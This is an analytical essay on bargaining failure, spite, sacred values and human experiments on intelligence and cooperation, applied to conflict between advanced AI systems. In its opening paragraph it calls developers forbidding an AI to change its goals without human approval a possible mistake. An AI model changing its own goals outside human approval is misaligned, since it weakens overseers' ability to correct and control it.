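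DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement. He worries that earlier systems or their developers will rule out these improvements by mistake. For instance, developers might forbid an AI system to change its goals without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if it could no longer reach anyone to ask.

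## Conflicts of values that leave no acceptable bargain

Agents with different terminal values, meaning things they want for their own sake, can often reach a deal more easily than agents who compete for the same thing. Suppose A and B must divide a forest and a lake. A values the forest at 80 and the lake at 20, while B values the forest at 20 and the lake at 80. If they split each in half, both get 50, but if A takes the forest and B takes the lake, both get 80. If both valued the forest at 80 and the lake at 20, neither could get more than 50 without leaving the other with less than 50.

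### Moral trade

Moral disagreements can produce gains of this kind too. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they think is worth more.

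People can also trade when they want opposite things. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since the donations would roughly cancel out, both would prefer to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own campaign spends money twice as well as the other. Each then sees the two donations together as equivalent to giving $500 to their own campaign, and prefers the deal if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to that campaign.

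Sometimes people find no acceptable bargain only because they have considered too few options. For example, two people might achieve more by working on one project together, but each thinks that helping with the other's project is slightly worse than working alone. Ord suggests that they could take turns, toss a coin, or have the person whose project they choose redirect some donations to the other's favourite charity.

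Moral trades are vulnerable to the problems in earlier sections. Victoria and Paul could each deposit money that they would forfeit by breaking the deal. But Victoria gains nothing if Paul was about to give up meat anyway, and even Paul may not know whether he was. Someone who sees no harm in eating meat might also start eating it in the hope of being paid to stop. Some moral views forbid certain actions whatever the other side offers, although Ord notes that this rules out only particular trades.

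### When the bargaining range is empty

Let $W_A$ and $W_B$ be what each side expects from conflict, judged by its own values. The bargaining range is empty if no feasible outcome $o$ satisfies both

$$u_A(o) > W_A \quad \text{and} \quad u_B(o) > W_B.$$

The feasible outcomes include lotteries, side payments and deals that combine several issues. In these conflicts, none of them is acceptable to both sides, unlike in the commitment problems of the previous section, where an acceptable outcome existed but one side would later have broken the deal. Whether an acceptable deal exists also depends on the odds of winning, since an agent that wants everything may still prefer a truce to a war it would almost certainly lose.

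Spite can empty the range. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so without spite both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70, as in the bargaining model. Now suppose each side values its own gain minus $s$ times the other's. A compares $x - s(100-x)$ from a split with $50 - 30s$ from war, and B makes the matching comparison. Neither refuses a split if

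$$\frac{50+70s}{1+s} \le x \le \frac{70+50s}{1+s},$$

which is a range of width $20(1-s)/(1+s)$.

| Spite ($s$) | Least A accepts | Most B lets A have | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 54 | 66 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.75 | 58.6 | 61.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The range narrows because each side's loss from the war is partly offset by its satisfaction at the other's loss. When $s$ is 1, each side cares only about how much more it gets than the other. War leaves A 20 ahead on average, and so does a 60–40 split, so both sides are indifferent between the two. Any other split would be worse than war for one of them.

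Spite on one side does much less damage. If A's spite is $s_A$ and B's is $s_B$, the width is

$$\frac{20\,(1 - s_A s_B)}{(1+s_A)(1+s_B)}.$$

If B has no spite and $s_A$ is 1, both still accept any split that gives A between 60 and 70. A's spite makes it a tougher bargainer, but B can avoid war by giving up more. No such split remains only if A cares about nothing except B's losses. A would then fight over any split that left B more than the 30 that B expects from war.

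### Other goals that rule out a bargain

An unforgiving agent, which accepts only its favourite settlement, does not always cause a conflict. If A's favourite split gives it 65, an ordinary B will agree, because B prefers any split that gives A less than 70 to fighting. If A insists on 75, B will fight. Clifton compares two unforgiving agents with different favourites to agents with incompatible commitments, except that they never chose them. Some human support for violence may have a similar source. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* reports that young Israeli Jews' support for violence had more to do with justice and meaning than with improving their circumstances.

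When both sides like risk, there may be no fixed split that both would accept over war, but they may still accept a lottery. Suppose A and B each value a share of $x$ at $x^2/100$, so half the prize is worth only 25 and the whole prize is worth 100. War is still worth 50 to A and 30 to B. To match war, A now needs a share of about 71 and B needs about 55, which together exceed the whole prize. But Powell's lottery with the same odds as the war is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both prefer it to war if the loser will honour the result.

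Some goals require the other side to be gone. In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) writes that Hitler offered Britain fairly generous terms but offered the Soviet Union only enslavement or annihilation. The Soviets therefore had no tolerable alternative to fighting. Atran also gives examples from both sides of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The leader of Palestinian Islamic Jihad told him in 2009 that he would never accept the existence of Israel, and members of the Israeli far right have long called for the "transfer" of Palestinians elsewhere. But the people such leaders claim to represent may want something different. Atran reports that most of the 500 Gazans surveyed in January 2025 preferred solutions short of Israel's elimination as acceptable and realistic.

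### Sacred values

A party may also refuse a deal because it thinks dividing or selling something is wrong in itself. Psychologists call such commitments sacred values, whether or not they are religious. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reported laboratory experiments in which people responded with moral outrage to trade-offs that put a price on sacred values.

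In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. They classed respondents as moral absolutists if they would accept no trade over an issue, however much it would benefit their people. By this measure, 46 percent of the settlers were absolutists about land, and more than 80 percent of the refugees were absolutists about their right to return to their former homes in Israel.

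The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. For settlers, one set of deals was:

- Basic deal: Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees, and there are two states.
- Deal with money: the same terms, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- Deal with a symbolic concession: the same terms, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

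The symbolic concession added little of material value, since the basic deal already kept the refugees out.

Material incentives reduced opposition among people who disliked the compromise but didn't regard the issue as sacred. Among absolutists, the incentives increased both anger and support for violent opposition. In some versions, the incentive was a life free from war rather than money. With symbolic concessions, the odds that settlers would express intense support for violence instead fell by about three quarters, and the odds that refugees would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack fell by roughly half.

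These results are hard to reconcile with a model in which adding money can only make an offer more attractive. But Ginges and colleagues measured emotions and support for violence, not whether anyone would accept a real treaty, so the results don't show that no deal was acceptable to both sides. Most of their statistical tests were also one-tailed, which makes it easier to confirm a predicted effect. If the results hold, more capable negotiators would learn not to offer money and would look for a concession that the other side respected. Better reasoning could solve part of the problem without changing anyone's values.

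Later evidence is mixed. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program*, asked Iranians about a deal in which Iran and Israel would give up their nuclear programmes. Some versions added $40 billion for Iran or a threat of further sanctions. Of the 1,418 participants asked about nuclear energy, 14 percent held it as a sacred value, and in this group the incentives and threats lowered approval and raised the anger participants predicted. A separate experiment on nuclear weapons, with 579 participants, found no such effect. But only 75 held a sacred value, and the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether energy and weapons differ.

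Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a similar effect among Indonesian religious students, who were less willing to compromise over Islamic law when offered a material incentive. Ginges and Atran worked on all three projects, so their results are not independent replications.

People also seem willing to compromise on sacred values in some cases. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a trade they would normally find outrageous once someone presents it as routine or as a tragic choice between two important values. Atran found some flexibility among leaders. Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, became angry at the idea of American aid as part of a deal, but called an Israeli apology for 1948 important "as a beginning". Benjamin Netanyahu said he could accept a deal if Palestinians sincerely recognized Israel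 and changed their textbooks. Atran acknowledges that both may have been posturing. An apology is also much easier to discuss than the return of houses and land, which Abu Marzouk said would still have to be addressed.

### Could reasoning change the values themselves?

The capability test holds goals fixed, but better reasoning might change them. The philosopher David Hume argued that it need not. Reasoning can correct a goal that depends on a mistake, such as wanting land for its oil when it has none. But a terminal value is not a claim about the world, so no fact can show it to be false. Someone who wants a rival to suffer, and knows exactly what the suffering will be like, has made no such mistake. To argue them out of it, we have to appeal to something else they care about, and another agent might not care about that.

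The philosopher Michael Smith argues that fully rational agents would come to want the same things, because a reason for one person to want an outcome is also a reason for anyone else in the same circumstances. People revise particular desires to fit principles they can defend, and they argue about ethics as if there were answers to find. The widespread rejection of slavery gives Smith's view some support, since argument helped change an institution that many societies had taken for granted.

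But people begin with similar emotions and needs, so agreement among them is weak evidence about agents that lack these. Consistency wouldn't make such agents agree either, because an agent with $s = 1$ ranks every outcome consistently. Hume's argument seems stronger for agents in general, although Smith may be right about many human disagreements. Even agents who agree on a moral theory can still conflict. Ord mentions two people who both believe that everyone should give special weight to their own family. Their shared theory gives them different aims, which could conflict if both families need the same house.

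Experiments suggest that changing people's beliefs about a conflict may not be enough to make them support conciliatory policies. Shulman, Reifen-Tagar and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict on attitudes*, told Jewish Israelis about the Northern Ireland peace process in four experiments. Participants generally came to see conflicts as more changeable and their own as less unique, but their support for these policies did not consistently rise. Social pressure may work better than information. In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, a small group of supporters of an Al Qaeda associate rated themselves less willing to fight and die for both sacred and non-sacred values after learning that their peers were less willing.

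### Why a little spite still matters

Clifton's view that such extreme goals are unlikely is plausible, because most goals require resources, which wars destroy. Milder spite could arise more easily. Evolutionary models show how natural selection can favour spite, and AI training that selects for relative success could do the same. An AI system that learns from human behaviour might also copy hostile biases that people would reject on reflection.

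The table applies some of the earlier examples to agents with different amounts of spite. Both sides are spiteful except in the private-information row, where only A is.

| Problem | $s = 0$ | $s = 0.5$ | $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception: gap between the two sides' estimates of A's chance of winning that closes the range | 20 points | 6.7 points | Any gap |
| Private information: chance that B has high costs above which A risks war | 43% | 33% | 27% |
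| Commitment: chance of another round needed to sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma (payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0) | 50% | 78% | Impossible |

Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 65 percent and B puts A's chance at 55 percent. Without spite, they can agree on any split that gives A between 55 and 65. With spite of $s = 0.5$, A wants at least 61.7 and B will allow at most 58.3, so no split satisfies both and the same error leads to war.

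In the private-information example, suppose B has high costs with probability 0.4. Without spite, A makes the safe demand and there is no war. If A's spite, $s_A$, is 0.5, A makes the larger demand, partly because it enjoys leaving B with less, and war follows 60 percent of the time. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, spite makes exploiting a cooperator more attractive and mutual cooperation less valuable, so the players need a longer expected future to keep cooperating.

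## Experiments with people on intelligence and cooperation

Laboratory games can come close to the capability test. Experimenters fix the payoffs and the available moves, then compare people who reason well with people who reason less well. They can't fix what the players want, but they can check whether the two groups want different things.

### Repeated games

*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) used this design at the University of Warwick, with 792 subjects across all treatments. Most were students with no training in game theory. The subjects took an intelligence test, and two days later higher and lower scorers played in separate sessions without being told why. Each person played a repeated game with one anonymous partner after another. After every round the game continued with probability 0.75, so it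 lasted four rounds on average.

In the main game, a prisoner's dilemma, each player got 48 if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. A lone defector got 50 and a lone cooperator got 12. The higher scorers and lower scorers cooperated at similar rates in their first five games. After that, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 percent among the higher scorers but stayed at about 40 percent among the lower scorers.

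Impatience can't explain the gap. By the earlier formula, grim trigger can sustain cooperation here if the chance of another round is at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 8 percent. But a player also has to expect some cooperation from others. If we weight each round by the chance of reaching it, the average payoffs per round are:

| Your strategy | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
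|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 48 | 21.75 |
| Always defect | 31.25 | 25 |

This is a stag hunt between strategies, and an easy one, since grim trigger is better than always defecting whenever the partner is more than about 16 percent likely to use grim trigger too. Proto and colleagues estimate that in the last five games, 53 percent of the lower scorers used grim trigger or a similar conditional strategy and 44 percent always defected. The conditional strategies paid 28 percent more than always defecting, but none of the defectors could see how everyone in the session was playing.

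Lower scorers were also more likely to defect right after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. They found no sign that the higher scorers were nicer, as both groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it felt right or made them feel good. When the chance of another round fell to one half, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one unusual session of higher scorers. At those odds, grim trigger is worth using only if the partner is at least 38 percent likely to use it too.

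The researchers also ran three other games with a continuation probability of 0.75. One was a version of Bach or Stravinsky with a compromise that pays each player 48, though either can gain by insisting on their favourite instead.

| Game | One-round gain from abandoning the efficient outcome | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | Large |
| Bach or Stravinsky with a compromise | 4 | Higher scorers compromised more often |
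| Stag hunt | None (loses 23) | No significant difference, and both groups soon cooperated |
| Bach or Stravinsky | None (loses at least 25) | Similar earnings, but higher scorers took turns more often |

Intelligence therefore mattered most where players had to give up a small gain now to avoid a larger loss later. In separate sessions, groups of more agreeable people cooperated about 10 percent more in the first round, but the difference was small in the long run.

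Nobody can assign intelligence at random, so an unmeasured trait that correlates with high scores might explain part of the gap. The higher scorers also decided faster and so played more games in the session. But even at equal levels of experience, 21 percent of them always defected, compared with 43 percent of the lower scorers. The main limit here is that players could punish a partner in the next round, so enforcement was built into the game. The experiment shows that ability helps people use such an opportunity, but it doesn't show what they would do without one.

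### Mixed groups and mistakes

*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) reports a second experiment, in which 214 people in Heidelberg played the same prisoner's dilemma. About half played in sessions separated by test score and the rest in mixed sessions. Over the first 20 games, the lower-scoring sessions cooperated about 22 percent less often than the mixed ones, and the higher-scoring sessions about 10 percent more often. The higher-scoring sessions later lost their lead over the mixed ones, but the lower-scoring sessions remained behind. Average earnings were higher in mixed sessions, so the lower scorers gained more from mixing than the higher scorers lost.

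When grouped with lower scorers, the higher scorers also became less likely to cooperate after a partner had defected against them. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players sometimes lose track of their own strategy or pick the wrong action. If two players using grim trigger each make such an error in 5 percent of rounds, the chance of at least one error within four rounds is $1 - 0.95^8$, or about 34 percent. These errors make conditional cooperation less rewarding, and harsher strategies do better. A skilled player's willingness to cooperate therefore depends partly on how reliable the other players are.

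Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that disclosing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because it made the more intelligent players less willing to trust less able partners. Disclosure also disrupted coordination in a version of Bach or Stravinsky where the two concerts were worth similar amounts, because the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred concert.

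Older evidence covers more people but is harder to interpret. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100 points on their university's average SAT score, an American admissions test. The result held in several robustness checks, but it compares universities rather than students. Richer or more trusting campuses could have both higher scores and more cooperation, even if the cleverer students on each campus cooperated no more than their classmates. Studies of pairs have given mixed results. Segal and Hershberger (1999) had twins play 100 rounds against each other and found a correlation of 0.31 between a pair's average IQ and how often both cooperated. Terhune (1974) found a correlation of 0.1 over 150 rounds, which was not statistically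 significant.

### Does reflection reduce cooperation in one-shot games?

When people play only once, better reasoning might instead make them less cooperative. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued in 2012 that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they stop to think. They suggested that people learn from everyday life, where they meet again, that cooperating benefits them, and that reflection lets them notice that an anonymous one-shot game is different. In their experiment, people in groups of four gave more to a common project when they had to decide within 10 seconds than when they had to wait at least that long.

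The *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 new runs of this experiment. Across all eligible participants, people under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait. Among those who obeyed the timing rules, people under pressure gave 10.37 points more. But 65.9 percent of the people under pressure missed the deadline, while 7.5 percent of the others answered too early. Excluding people who broke the rules can create a difference even if the deadline changed nobody's choice. If generous people decide faster, dropping slow answers from the hurried group makes that group look more generous.

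In *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, Rand (2017) replied that so few people met the deadline that the full comparison could hide a real effect of up to about 5.5 points. He also found that the difference among people who obeyed the rules did not shrink when he adjusted for traits such as trust and experience with similar games. This is some evidence against biased selection, but he acknowledged that unmeasured traits could still explain the difference.

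Later evidence weakens his case. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven 2020) covers 82 experiments with 29,315 participants, which used several ways of encouraging intuition. Together they showed a small positive effect on cooperation, but there was no discernible effect without the six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Telling people to follow their emotions may also hint at the answer the experimenter wants.

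These experiments are only indirect evidence about ability, because thinking for longer is not the same as reasoning better. The more direct evidence is mixed. Proto and colleagues cite a one-shot trust game in which people with higher IQ scores sent their partners more money than self-interested players would, and were more responsive when it was their turn to repay. They also cite Palacios-Huerta and Volij, who studied a game in which players take turns to either let a prize grow or take the larger share and end the game. Reasoning backward from the last turn favours taking the larger share immediately, and people who were better at this reasoning came closer to doing so.

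### Matching and minimum effort

People can be very good at matching each other's choices even when no option is more rewarding than another. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, asked some students to name any flower and others to name the flower that an unseen partner would name. About a third of the first group chose a rose, compared with about two thirds of the second. So the second group looked for the answer that would stand out to someone else, rather than just reporting their own favourites. Their shared language and culture made this possible, and the experiment did not test whether more intelligent students did it better.

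Groups can still do badly when everyone wants the same outcome. van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 people each choose a number from 1 to 7 without talking. A player who chose $e_i$ received, in dollars,

$$0.60 + 0.20 \min(e_1, \dots, e_n) - 0.10\, e_i.$$

Each player got $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when anyone else chose 1 got $0.10. Nearly a third of the players chose 7 in the first round, but by the tenth most had moved to 1, the choice everyone makes in the worst equilibrium.

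The players had good reason to be careful. If each of the others will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. A player with one partner therefore needs to be more than 50 percent sure that the partner will choose 7, while a player with 14 others who choose independently needs to be about 95 percent sure of each, since $0.95^{14}$ is about one half. Pairs who played together repeatedly usually reached 7.

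*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) attributes the pattern to uncertainty about what the others will do. Standard refinements of equilibrium theory do not explain the pattern. Brilliant players could face the same uncertainty, though they might expect more of one another. The experiment did not measure intelligence, so it cannot show how much intelligence would help. The Warwick stag hunt doesn't settle this either, because it had only two players, and each needed to be just 52 percent sure that the other would cooperate.

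### Bargaining over what is fair

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which misjudgement alone prevented deals. Pairs of students played the two sides in a lawsuit by an injured motorcyclist who wanted $100,000. Both sides read the same case file, and both lost money if they failed to settle and the judge set the award. Students who played the motorcyclist nevertheless predicted awards about $14,500 higher than students on the other side did.

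This was misperception rather than private information, since neither side knew anything the other didn't. In one experiment, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle if they knew their roles before reading the file, but only 6 percent failed if they learned their roles afterwards. Telling people about the bias did not help, because they tended to think it affected the other side. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced failures from 35 to 4 percent.

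Better reasoners might not need such an exercise, but the experiments did not compare people by ability, so they don't show this. They also left out most of the harder bargaining problems. Participants had no secrets to protect, and a judge would impose an outcome if talks failed.

### Beyond the human range

In experiments at Warwick, people with higher intelligence test scores did much better in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they could punish defection, but showed no clear advantage in a two-person stag hunt that almost everyone could solve. Bargaining experiments show that correcting a bias can produce agreement, but they don't measure how much intelligence would help when someone has a reason to lie.

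Even the Warwick result may not extend to much more capable agents. Test scores in Heidelberg ran from about 76 to 127 on the IQ scale, and much of the benefit seemed to come from making fewer mistakes. An agent that already follows its strategy perfectly can't gain any more this way. Further ability might instead help it reason back from a known final round or find breaches its partner can't detect. The players in these games could do neither, because the ending was random and each saw exactly what the other had done.

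People also have broadly similar emotions and norms, which other agents may lack. These may have helped both groups to start out cooperating at similar rates. The players had only two buttons to choose between, so we can't infer from their behaviour how more capable agents would use new moves, such as proving what they will do next.

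## What the history of wars shows about misperception and incentives

Leaders often go to war with false beliefs. In 1914, all the governments that went to war expected it to be short, and Germany expected Britain to stay neutral. In the summer of 1939, Hitler doubted that Britain would fight. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) lists many such errors from before both world wars but warns that listing them does not show that they caused the wars.

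Scholars study wars more than peaceful relations, which makes it hard to tell whether misperception makes war more likely. Governments at peace may misread each other just as often. Hindsight can also make a reasonable judgment look like a careless one. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, predicted that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. He was right, but Jervis doubts that he had more evidence or reasoned better than the military officials who disagreed. The capability test corrects only errors that can be detected from the available evidence, and the officials' error may not have been one of them.

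### Spirals and real conflicts

In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences, but each mistakes the other's defensive measures for aggression. Each arms in response, which seems to confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand, and war starts because it underestimates how willing others are to fight. The models imply opposite policies. Reassurance calms a spiral but may encourage an aggressor, and the threats that deter an aggressor make a spiral worse.

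Jervis argues that people who disagree about which model to apply mostly disagree about a particular state's intentions. The same events can fit both models, because threats and arms build up step by step either way. Relations between the United States and Japan worsened throughout the 1930s, until the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later. Jervis thinks this escalation, though it looks like a spiral, mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Japan was willing to risk defeat rather than give up dominating China, and the United States was willing to fight to prevent that domination. Historians have disagreed similarly about the Seven Years' War between Britain and France. Patrice Higonnet claimed that nobody wanted the war and that the two governments accidentally magnified a trivial dispute. Geoffrey Blainey replied that they were competing for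 mastery of North America from the start.

Some spirals involve no misperception. A government that backs down after committing money and prestige loses more than one that never took a stand, so contesting an issue can raise the stakes. American intelligence analysts described this problem in 1953 when considering how the Soviet Union and China would react to more military pressure in Korea. They thought both governments would probably accept an armistice if they clearly saw the consequences of refusing beforehand. But the analysts also thought it would be very hard to convince the two governments before the pressure began, and that afterwards their prestige would be at stake. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use "spiral model" only for conflicts that misperception feeds, and treat spirals that come from real competition for security separately.

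Still, Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful tend to assume others know it too. When American troops were advancing towards the Chinese border in Korea, Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought China understood that the United States was no threat to it and so would not intervene. When it did, American leaders concluded that China was implacably hostile. Better reasoners could correct this bias by working out how their actions look from the other side.

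More capable leaders would still find it hard to learn what the other side really wants. Jervis cites a historian's view that reading the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured even the most anti-Russian member of Benjamin Disraeli's cabinet. But if the tsar had expected the British to read the telegrams, he could have written them to deceive, so they would have been weak evidence of his intentions.

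### Can both sides expect to win?

Blainey also gave the best-known version of mutual optimism, the claim that wars start when both sides expect to gain more by fighting than by negotiating. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, object that each side should learn something from the other's willingness to fight. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to bet, the higher number gains 1, the lower loses 1, and each also pays a cost of less than 1/6. If either declines, both get nothing. The table shows a player's expected gain from a bet, before the cost.

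| Own roll | If the other always bets | If the other bets on 4, 5 or 6 | If the other bets only on 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/6 | −2/3 | −1 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 0 |

Naive players look only at the first column and bet on 4 or more, so two naive players will both bet a quarter of the time. A player who expects the other to play this way should use the second column, where only a 6 is worth betting on. But if both reason this way, they both bet only when both have rolled a 6, and then they pay the cost for a certain tie, so neither ever bets.

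The general proof is short. Let $W$ be the set of situations in which war occurs, $p$ a side's chance of winning, $r$ its share in a settlement and $c$ its cost of war. Both sides choose war only if, on average across $W$,

$$E[p_A \mid W] \ge E[r_A + c_A \mid W] \quad \text{and} \quad E[p_B \mid W] \ge E[r_B + c_B \mid W].$$

The two chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the two shares. Adding the inequalities therefore gives 1 ≥ 1 plus the costs of war, which is impossible. The proof assumes that both sides start from the same prior, that both know when war is about to happen, and that either can choose a settlement instead. Fey and Ramsay get the same result when both leaders ignore bad news, so perfect reasoning isn't necessary.

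In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) mainly criticize the assumption that either side can choose a settlement. They argue that this assumption rules out war by itself, because it lets one state impose terms on another that would rather fight. In their account, optimism causes war through the gamble described earlier, in which A offers little because it thinks B is probably weak, and a strong B refuses. Fey and Ramsay had objected that A would learn of its mistake from B's refusal, and would make a better offer if it had a hotline to B.

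But A may not learn enough from one refusal. Suppose a prize is worth 100, each side would lose 10 by fighting, and B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 25, 50 or 75 percent. B will settle for 15, 40 or 65. A does best by offering 15, which is worth 46.7 to A on average, compared with 45 from offering 40 and 35 from offering 65. If B refuses, A knows that B isn't weak. Yet if A unexpectedly got a second chance, it would offer 40 (worth 37.5 on average) and still risk war, rather than offer 65, which would guarantee peace. Slantchev and Tarar add that if A could always prevent an attack by reopening talks, it would never need to concede anything.

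The dispute over mutual optimism and war is partly about definitions. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, argue that when either side can start a war, war can occur without mutual optimism and mutual optimism without war. Slantchev and Tarar call the side making an offer optimistic whenever it thinks a low offer is worth the risk of war, and by that definition war and mutual optimism always go together in their basic model. Both accounts imply that conflicting estimates would not lead agents to fight if they shared a prior and all their evidence. Agents who reasoned well but kept secrets would avoid the naive bet of fighting because each expects to win, but one might still risk war by making a low offer. Sharing evidence may not reconcile their estimates if their priors differ. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an AI system's priors could depend on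 the random settings its training starts from.

### Which errors mattered in 1914 and 1962?

Germany and Austria attacked in 1914 largely because they believed their position would worsen with time, and German leaders especially feared Russia's growing strength. Jervis suspects that misjudged intentions that July were not crucial. Germany would probably have gone to war even if it had known that it would have to fight Britain as well as France and Russia. Leaders also overrated the advantage of attacking first, which made the crisis harder to control, but Germany's fear of decline did not depend entirely on that belief. This suggests a commitment problem like the one in the shifting-power example.

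The leaders' failure to foresee a long war may have mattered a great deal. Jervis thinks they would have preferred concessions to a general war if they had known it would last four years. A modest correction to their expectations might not have been enough. In the earlier example, A attacks when war costs it 10, and would hold back only if it expected war to cost it more than 40. If A raises its estimate of war's cost and expects a later war to be just as costly, it also expects a worse settlement tomorrow, so peace becomes less attractive too.

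Historians still disagree about what Germany wanted before the First World War. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that its leaders deliberately risked a general war to gain world power, and many of his colleagues rejected this. British officials debated Germany's intentions before the war, and Jervis writes that we still can't be sure whether the view that guided British policy was correct. If Germany did want to dominate Europe, better understanding would have shown Britain that the conflict between them was real.

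In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, by contrast, both governments would probably have preferred surrender to nuclear war, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. This made the crisis a game of Chicken. Jervis argues that such a game leads to war only if a side commits itself irrevocably because it wrongly expects the other to retreat, or loses control of its forces, for example after letting local commanders decide whether to fire nuclear weapons. Quick, reliable communication reduces both dangers, and the two governments set up a direct hotline the following year.

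The Center on Long-Term Risk claims that even superintelligence would not have guaranteed that Kennedy and Khrushchev avoided disaster in the Cuban Missile Crisis, because better reasoning does not determine which side should give way. This follows from bargaining theory, but the crisis is weak evidence for it, since two leaders of ordinary ability reached a settlement.

### Why some wars last for years

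It is easy to pick individual cases that suit a theory, so it helps to compare many wars. *Logics of War* (Weisiger 2013) combines statistics on wars between states over the past two centuries with nine case studies, including the Second World War. Most wars last for days, weeks or months and kill thousands of people, but a few last for years and kill hundreds of thousands or millions. Weisiger tests three explanations for why those few are longer and deadlier.

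Wars that start because leaders expected an easy victory tend to be limited, because fighting usually corrects the mistake quickly and with fairly few deaths, and the two sides can then settle. Wars fought for domestic political reasons also tend to be limited, because leaders find them harder to continue as the fighting intensifies. But fighting does not solve a commitment problem, such as when a state attacks to prevent its own decline. States that do this tend to have ambitious aims and to keep them even when the war goes badly. Their opponents may take the attack as proof of an aggressive nature, refuse to negotiate and demand unconditional surrender. Weisiger concludes that wars of this kind are the most destructive.

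If he is right, better forecasting could prevent many wars but a smaller share of the deaths. The First World War fits his argument. By the end of 1914, nobody could still expect a short war, yet the fighting went on for almost four more years.

Nobody can observe a war's cause directly, and a scholar who knows that a war was long may be quicker to find a commitment problem in it. Comparing wars also leaves out the crises that ended peacefully, so it can help explain why some wars last longer than others, but not how often misperceptions or commitment problems lead to war.

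### Iraq and the danger of inspection

Better intelligence about Iraq's weapons might not have prevented the 2003 invasion. The United States invaded largely to end Iraq's pursuit of weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated afterwards, found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996. But according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), Iraq planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended and still had the experts to do so. An accurate report in 2003 would therefore have left the United States worrying about what Iraq would do later.

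Iraq also had a reason not to prove that it had disarmed. It obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American analysts had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War and concealed most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. They therefore did not treat the lack of direct evidence as a sign that Iraq had stopped. The war involved a false belief, private information that Iraq could not safely reveal, and promises that neither side could trust.

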